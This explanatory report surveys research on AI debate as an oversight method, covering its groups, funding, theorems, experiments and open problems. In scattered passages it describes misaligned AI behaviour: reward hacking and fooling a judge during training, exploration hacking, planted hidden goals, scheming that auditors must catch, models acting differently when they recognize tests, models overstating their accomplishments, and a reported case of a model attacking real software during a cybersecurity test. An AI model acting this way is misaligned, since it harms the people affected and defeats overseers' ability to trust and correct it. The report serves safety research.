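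Two decisions shaped the list. The team put honesty first, because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and because honest systems could help with other safety research without sabotaging it. It also aimed for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will meet a specification given enough training time, good enough human data and a large enough model. It chose this aim because it feared that it would learn too little about future models from tests on current ones, and that full formal verification would be too hard. It admitted it was far from having such a guarantee.

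The agenda included experiments too. In one proposed test, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) secretly trains a bad goal into a model. Other researchers then apply debate training without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behavior remains. The agenda also included the question of whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice.

A commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but welcomed the subproblems, since many would be useful for other methods. The commenter doubted that systematic human error could be one of them, because every error looks systematic in a detailed enough model of people. In reply, the team cited Irving's limit on how often people are wrong, which avoids the need to model each error. The team added that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the alignment problem, which was encouraging because exploration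 hacking might be solvable.

### Grants for outside researchers

The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers, opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million by the first awards. OpenAI, where the research on debate began, gave £5.6 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000.

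The call for proposals listed ten subproblems on debate. UK AISI warned applicants not to read the level of detail as a ranking, since the detail mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. UK AISI lists two theorists among the fund's advisers: Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. Both endorsed the search for provable guarantees.

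The awards covered a much wider range of subjects. Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is the closest to debate of the three projects the announcement describes. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.

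The second project uses the economics of incentives and information to study how to govern AI systems. The third tests a training algorithm designed to reach solutions with known probabilities. If the algorithm works at scale, it could help answer where training ends up, which matters for debate too. The announcement does not include debate's share of the £27 million.

AISI had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now calls a similar program that year unlikely. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

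### AISI after June 2026

In June 2026 Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left to start Resolution with Jacob Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and other members of the alignment team. UK AISI's general agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, still commits AISI to developing better debate protocols and testing whether they work, but it dates from 2025 and describes itself as a snapshot.

Newer documents suggest that the institute has moved toward testing existing models. Of the eight positions listed in UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, two concern alignment, and neither is in debate or theory. One is a lead for work on the risks of AI agents, and the other is a researcher or engineer for the Alignment Red Team. A few vacancies are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff do, but the red team's description of itself and its recent work are consistent with this shift.

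According to *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from the research mentoring program MATS, the team tests companies' models before release for tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control, and studies whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, October 2026) reported that AISI had published guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate leading models.

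One project that the red team has offered to trainees still concerns honesty. It would measure how often models overstate what they have achieved on long, difficult tasks by comparing a model's final report with what the model actually did. Its grading method borrows from scalable oversight. This kind of test can detect dishonesty, whereas the debate research aimed to find rewards that would make models honest.

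### Resolution

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, combines former AISI staff with researchers from Timaeus. Timaeus is a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn one solution instead of another. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in mathematics to do this work. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

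Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Of this, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. The other $108 million is roughly three times the Alignment Project's first funding round.

Debate is one method within one of the five research areas that Resolution lists:

- scalable oversight, which includes debate, amplification and Scientist AI
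- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which try to make informal reasoning about a model precise enough for a machine to check
- game theory
- personas, or the patterns behind the different characters a model can adopt

The list may change as Resolution hires research directors, who will each have considerable freedom. The founders do not consider any single approach highly likely to succeed, but they hope that partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. In one of their examples, learning theory might show which of debate's equilibria practical training can reach. It might also identify the moments in training when a reward has the most influence, and debate could then help decide what to reward at those moments.

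AISI wanted problems that outsiders could solve separately, while Resolution wants specialists who talk to one another all the time. Resolution's founders argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that share ideas only every six months will get very few chances to do so. They also want AI systems to do much of the research, which makes problems with checkable proofs more attractive.

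Resolution plans to prove theorems that assume certain things about training, then move real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Its first two announcements describe the organization and its plans, and contain no new results on debate.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has two lines of defense against a misaligned model. The first, which includes debate, is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people oversee it. The second is to monitor and restrict the model in case the training fails.

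The company does both theoretical and experimental work on debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen has helped write the main theoretical papers since 2023, often with outside theorists. Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others run experiments, and Brown-Cohen also co-wrote their August 2026 training study.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains why the experimenters think debate is worth pursuing. They expect that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. Correct answers will be missing for many important tasks, such as summarizing a coding agent's long work record, doing open-ended research and weighing competing values. Other ways to stop a model from fooling its judge include updating the judge during training and limiting how far the model can change. The experimenters think debate is more likely than these methods to keep working as models improve, because it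 uses the model's growing ability to help the judge.

Their next priority is to balance the game in a less restrictive way than by limiting the critic's word count. This problem arose in the training runs and has no counterpart in the theorems. The theorists want to know which arguments a debate can settle. Although the two groups share an author, DeepMind has not published an experiment on the recursive protocols its theorists helped design.

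Anthropic, which helps fund the Alignment Project, names systematic human error as debate's weak point in its recommended research directions.

Companies may adopt parts of debate for reasons other than safety. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model for mathematical reasoning, whose training used criticism to produce better proofs. One model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism, much as in the original argument for debate.

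### University researchers

The October 2026 protocol came largely from universities. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin, Lijie Chen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Brown-Cohen is the only author from a company. A Coefficient Giving grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson funded Li, and an institute of the US National Science Foundation funded Xun.

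Complexity theorists choose problems partly by what they can prove, which can take them away from debate altogether. Chen, Kalai and Xi removed the second debater, which also removed several of the problems on AISI's list. Goldwasser and others have studied models that prove their own answers correct. A 2023 paper by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and others, cited by Li and colleagues, is closer to debate and studies how to learn the equilibrium of a debate game. Its algorithms keep both the computation and the judge's effort manageable even when the number of possible strategies is exponentially large. This addresses whether training can reach an equilibrium, although in a simpler setting than language model training.

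Experiments with human judges do not follow a common research agenda. Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues all chose topics with known answers and debates that current models can carry out in ordinary prose. None of them attempted the test of prover-estimator debate that AISI includes in its list of cognitive science problems.

Another topic on the same AISI list, closer to the institute's current work, is how well people can audit the actions of an AI system that may be scheming. An auditor would see almost only harmless actions and might stop paying attention before the rare harmful one. In a debate, by contrast, an opposing debater can direct the judge's attention.

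### The ten problems on AISI's list

AISI wrote its ten subproblems with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the protocol of Li and colleagues existed. The last subproblem concerns Bayesian methods such as Scientist AI, which estimate how probable a claim is given all the evidence instead of arguing for one side. Calculating this probability exactly can take exponential time, even for a moderately sized network of claims. AISI therefore expects that any theorem will have to guarantee something weaker, such as probabilities that a limited test of outcomes cannot distinguish from the exact ones.

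| Problem | Who has worked on it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduce the bound on Bob's work, or prove that it cannot be lower | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Bypassed: Bob no longer estimates probabilities |
| 2. Bring back counterarguments and cross-examination | Barnes and colleagues, for an earlier protocol | Open: Bob can reject a fragile argument but cannot question Alice |
| 3. Let Alice succeed with less accurate estimates | Li and colleagues | Partly bypassed: Bob chooses where the debate goes, but Alice must still answer the subclaims correctly |
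| 4. Find a faster way to construct Bob's strategy, and the right definition of stability | Brown-Cohen and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Construction bypassed for simple aggregators; definition settled for black-box judges |
| 5. Show that preventing deliberate mistakes requires less stability | AISI, which suggested a related test of honesty | Open |
| 6. Turn fragile arguments in ordinary language into stable ones | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Open: their method needs independent evidence |
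| 7. Get honest answers when debaters have less computing power | Li and colleagues; Chen, Kalai and Xi | Partly solved: Bob can be weak if the argument is stable and the aggregator simple |
| 8. Stop debaters from gaining by withholding good moves | Buhl and colleagues; Jang and colleagues; Brown and colleagues | Open: there are experiments but no protocol |
| 9. Let Bob block questions that exploit systematic human error | Irving | Open for debaters with limited computing power |
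| 10. Find similar results for Bayesian methods | LawZero, which is building such a system | Open |

The October protocol made the most progress on problems 1, 3, 4 and 7, which concern what the debaters must compute. It did little for the problems about language, people and training, which are harder to state mathematically and therefore harder to hand to an outside specialist.

The table also shows a risk in AISI's method, since a narrow subproblem can lose its importance when someone changes the protocol. A researcher who had spent a year lowering the bound on the estimator's work would have improved a protocol that now has a simpler alternative for the same class of problems. But detailed work on a protocol can be useful even if the protocol does not last. The people who developed the alternative had studied the old protocol closely enough to find and repair an error in its proof.

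It is less clear whether AISI's list or money contributed. Li and colleagues do not cite the list or name the Alignment Project as a funder. Their paper is good evidence that outside complexity theorists can advance research on debate quickly, but not that the grants caused them to.

### First priorities and gaps

The groups now have different priorities. Resolution wants confidence in a system before anyone trains it, and cares most about how results from different fields fit together. DeepMind's experimenters want a training run that stays accurate when nobody has the correct answers. University theorists look for the strongest provable guarantee, and researchers who run human experiments study whether judges become more accurate. AISI, which once tried to connect all of these, now seems most concerned with how existing models behave.

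Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and also paid for part of the work on the October protocol, so if it lost interest in debate, both Resolution and some of the university theory could suffer. Resolution has a small budget for outside grants but does not plan to train early-career researchers, whom AISI's academic grants could have reached.

Systematic human error is the clearest example of a problem that many people name but no group has taken responsibility for. Solving it requires psychologists and complexity theorists to work together, but AISI put the psychological and theoretical halves of the problem on separate lists. Resolution's five areas do not include human judgment, and DeepMind's training study used an AI judge. Some of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to cognitive scientists and may help, but none of the three projects in its announcement addresses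 the problem.

Another gap, which would take fewer resources to fill, is training debaters under the October protocol. The theorists have the protocol, and DeepMind has experience with training. Resolution has ruled out large training runs but plans small and medium-sized experiments, which would be enough for a first test on computer programs with planted faults. None of the three groups has announced such a test.

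## Theory first or experiments first

Irving and his colleagues at Resolution want more theoretical work on debate's open problems, while Barnes is keener on careful experiments. Neither side rejects the other's approach, so they disagree mainly about priorities.

### The case for theory

Debate has to work for AI systems that are better than people at almost everything, but no such system exists to experiment on. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways to study such systems in advance. Researchers can study the most capable current models, as AI companies mostly do. They can design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later. Or they can write a mathematical model of a superhuman system and work out which oversight methods would be reliable for it. Irving thinks companies rely too heavily on studying current models, because models may behave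 differently once people can no longer check their work.

Irving's distrust of extrapolation comes partly from experience. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow project had a model that avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided them in its answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he does not want to depend on it.

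He also said that current models can sustain an adversarial argument for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. He cited no study, but even a small error rate would have this effect. If a model has a 5% chance of losing track of the argument on each turn, it will get through 86% of three-turn arguments without doing so, but only 8% of 50-turn arguments. Researchers would learn little about long debates from experiments with such a model. This part of the case may soon stop applying, since models are quickly getting better at long tasks.

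Proofs also apply more broadly than experiments. An experiment tests one protocol with particular models, while the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved applies to every protocol that checks the same kind of argument tree and treats human judgment as a black box. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau made the related point that test sets such as GPQA (hard science questions) and StrongREJECT (harmful requests that a model should refuse) cover some of the behavior that matters, but nobody can list every case in advance. Proofs can also reveal alternatives to debate. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that one prover is enough for some tasks, which researchers would be unlikely to discover by training two debaters.

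Irving's last argument is that developers may get no second try if a very capable model turns out to have dangerous aims. They can usually recover when a model turns out to be weak, as DeepMind did with its Go program, AlphaGo. Irving recalled that an early version seemed superhuman when it played against itself but then lost badly to a person, so the team changed something and tried again.

Resolution's founding post sums up the case for theory first with the slogan "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution also concedes there that its theories will be toy versions of reality, so even after a formal proof, a further experiment could reduce the remaining doubt. The slogan is much more convincing as advice about which ideas to pursue than as a claim about how far to trust a trained system.

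### The case for experiments

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes said she was excited about experiments that would make debate work in practice and a bit less excited about pure theory, though she thought work combining the two could help. She wanted researchers to test whether informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

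Researchers need about 1,250 debates in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 70% to 75%. They need only 29 debates to show with 95% confidence that judges are right more than 90% of the time, provided the judges get all 29 right. With 250 hours in total, judges could spend about six minutes on each debate in the first study and more than eight hours on each in the second.

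The second study can also be useful when it fails, because the researchers have time to find out why. That is how Barnes and her colleagues found one flaw after another in their physics debates.

Irving agreed with much of this. He said most later experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he had recently been recommending Barnes's high standard to Pfau.

However, her standard has limits. A run of 29 correct verdicts is evidence only about the debaters who took part, and a more skilled liar might still win. The reliability it shows is also far below what some uses of AI would need. Showing that judges are right more than 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 debates without an error. Small experiments are good at finding flaws but cannot show that serious ones are very rare.

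Researchers who train debaters have a different argument for experiments, which is that some effects appear only during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, measured how a critic affects a judge's verdicts but not what a model would learn from those verdicts. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that the main benefit of debate emerges in training.

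The DeepMind team also tried several sensible ideas that failed in ways none of the theorems about debate would have predicted. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it graded one alone, although comparing two might seem easier. When the team asked the model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Allowing draws in debates did not help either.

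The strongest reply to Irving in the DeepMind paper is that if developers use each generation of models to judge debates between models of the next, the judge will always be only somewhat weaker than the debaters, and researchers can already study a gap of that size. This is plausible, but it assumes that each judge is trustworthy. The team acknowledges that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that a human judge facing a superhuman debater might fail in other ways. The team also does not know why accuracy levels off below what training on correct answers achieves.

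### Which approach has found the obstacles

The history of debate research gives some evidence about what each approach is good for.

| Obstacle | How researchers found it | Effect on the other side's work |
|---|---|---|
| Words that change meaning during a debate | Debates between people | Led to cross-examination and a stronger theorem |
| Obfuscated arguments | Debates between people | Led to doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate |
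| Critics who overrun the judge | Training runs | No theorem covers it yet |
| Honest debaters who pursue hidden aims | Proof by Holland and colleagues | No experiment reported |
| Fragile arguments that take too many questions to check | Proof by Li and colleagues | No experiment reported |
| Judging errors that multiply during learning | Proof by Lechner and colleagues | No experiment reported |

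So far, experiments have influenced theory more than theory has influenced experiments. Irving pointed out that researchers discovered obfuscated arguments by experiment, although the problem is easy to describe in theory. The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so researchers could have asked from the start what happens without it. They learned how much this question mattered only after a series of debates failed.

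The comparison is a little unfair to theory, because the three proofs in the table date from September to November 2026 and experimenters have had little time to respond. The proofs also contain details that would be hard to find by trial and error. Holland and colleagues show that the information a debater can leak grows with the square of the bias in its reports, so halving the bias cuts the leak to about a quarter. They also propose a partial remedy, which checks for biases that persist over several rounds but gives the judge more work. An experimenter who looked only at verdicts would miss both the leak and the remedy's effect.

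Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes. This result challenges the basic idea of debate, but the cases are specially constructed, and only experiments can show whether language models face anything similar.

The experiments that changed the theory used people as debaters. This weakens Irving's argument about models losing track, since people can already sustain the long arguments he wants to study. Human debaters are a small-scale stand-in for more capable AI systems, and he and Askell recommended this approach in 2019.

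An experiment that follows a theorem too closely can also fail to test it. Brown-Cohen and Irving warned that prover-estimator debate, implemented exactly as written, might be too restrictive to work as a training method, and they listed its main features for experimenters to explore. Guan and Hou followed the written protocol closely, but their very small models did not always obey its basic rules. Even before training, some of the estimator's apparently perfect scores came from debates where it failed to give a valid probability.

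### Describing an obstacle, then reproducing it

In an intermediate approach, theorists describe an obstacle precisely and experimenters build a small test in which it should appear. This is Irving's second way of studying future systems, and Resolution plans to use it to screen out false progress. Suppose ten of 1,000 ideas would work, and a theoretical analysis and an experiment each wrongly approve 5% of the others. Either test alone lets through about 50 bad ideas. If their errors are independent, only two or three pass both. But the errors may not be independent. For example, if the analysis assumes a reliable judge and the experiment uses problems that the judge finds easy, both will approve a protocol that fails with less reliable judges.

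Pfau's "proof advice" dataset is one such test, which stands in for research advice in general. Debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof.

For example, suppose a textbook proves that there are infinitely many primes, and the question is whether its proof uses the fact that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The book gives Euclid's proof, which multiplies a list of primes together and adds one. The dishonest debater can present Euler's proof, which is also correct but does use the sum. A judge who checks every line will find no mistake, because the dispute is about which proof the author chose. The honest debater might argue that the book is for beginners, that Euclid's proof is shorter, and that the result comes before the chapter on infinite sums.

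The researchers can look up the answer, so they can measure how often honest debaters win and whether they still win when one of their reasons is removed. If they usually win, even with a reason removed, stable arguments may be common even where judgment depends on taste. If they often lose, or their case depends on a single reason, Barnes's worry about arguments that are true but fragile would apply to much of the advice that people want from AI systems.

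The dataset would need obscure textbooks or unpublished lecture notes, since an AI judge might have memorized a famous book. It would also test only half of the problem, because both debaters can read the proof, and so neither ever knows that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. To test the other half, experimenters could have Alice falsely claim that the product of two large primes is prime, withhold the factors, and measure whether Bob's probabilities keep her reward close to zero.

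Pfau proposed the dataset in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a version of it. He and Irving want such tests for different reasons. Pfau expects language models to keep generalizing usefully from tasks with checkable answers to tasks whose answers are harder to check. If they do, debate's practical value depends on how much reliability it adds and what the training costs, which only experiments can measure. Irving trusts generalization less, so he cares more about knowing whether a method could work at all.

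### What automated proofs change

Resolution's plan depends on AI systems doing much of the research, and Resolution expects theory to benefit most. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practice proving theorems and get accurate feedback without a human judge. Resolution's founding post cites the 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled more open problems, so proving a clearly stated theorem is becoming much less of an obstacle.

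Some questions about debate are already clear enough for an AI system to work on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of bits a judge must read is closely tied to the size of the smallest calculation that answers the question. A proof that a judge must read more than 43 bits to settle a certain problem would therefore imply that no calculation with fewer than about a trillion steps can solve it. Proving such lower bounds is a central open problem in complexity theory, and it requires no knowledge of human judges.

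As of early December 2026, no AI system appears to have solved a published open problem about debate. Li and colleagues thank only their funders. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge access to OpenAI's models, but this does not show that a model proved any of their theorems. Researchers may use AI without mentioning it, so the published record is weak evidence of how much AI has contributed.

Deciding what to prove may be the harder work. Both Irving and Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions is the creative part, and Resolution adds that current models lack the judgment of the best human researchers. For example, a proof checker might have caught the error in the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem a year earlier, but researchers would still have had to decide which definition of stability to use instead.

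Lechner and colleagues offer another example. Most debate theory assumes that AI systems' advantage over people comes from having more computing power. They think a real system's advantage is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people have not. They therefore count the mistakes debaters make while learning how the judge decides, and this new definition led to their results about cooperation. A system that only searched for proofs in the older model would not have found those results.

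Assumptions about people are even harder to check, because a proof checker cannot test them. Suppose an AI system earns a reward for each theorem it proves about safe debate. The easiest way to earn more is to assume that human answers are always right, or that evidence is always independent. The proofs would be valid, but someone would have to notice that the assumptions are false. Resolution acknowledges this danger, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-catch mistakes in automated research, and is not confident that automation will work in time.

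Making proofs easier to produce could therefore strengthen the case for experiments with people. If an AI system can quickly work out what follows from any assumption, researchers' main uncertainty will be which assumptions are true. AI agents can already run many experiments on other models, but studying how people judge still requires people. Irving hopes that the right definitions will need only shallow mathematics. If so, a few good experiments on human judgment might be enough to suggest them.

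### What would favor each strategy

The best evidence for putting theory first would be a theorem that predicts a failure before anyone sees it in training. Researchers could look for one using the protocol of Li and colleagues. With one level of argument and a combined slack of 0.002, the limit on Alice's wrong answers is 0.8% when ρ is 4 and 10% when ρ is 50. Researchers could train her at several values of ρ and see whether her error rate rises as arguments become more fragile. If it did, and stayed within the limit, they would have more reason to trust the theory where they cannot check the answers. The case for theory first would also be stronger if a protocol worked well for several generations of models and then failed for a reason that theorists had already described.

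The case for putting experiments first would be stronger if a method with no proof behind it kept working as the gap between debaters and judge widened, on tasks whose answers the experimenters knew and the judge did not. It would also be stronger if skilled liars, given weeks to practice, rarely built an obfuscated argument that fooled well-trained judges. Obfuscated arguments, the obstacle that has shaped debate theory since 2020, would then matter much less in practice, and the flaws that did appear in those debates would be better guides to what theorists should study next.
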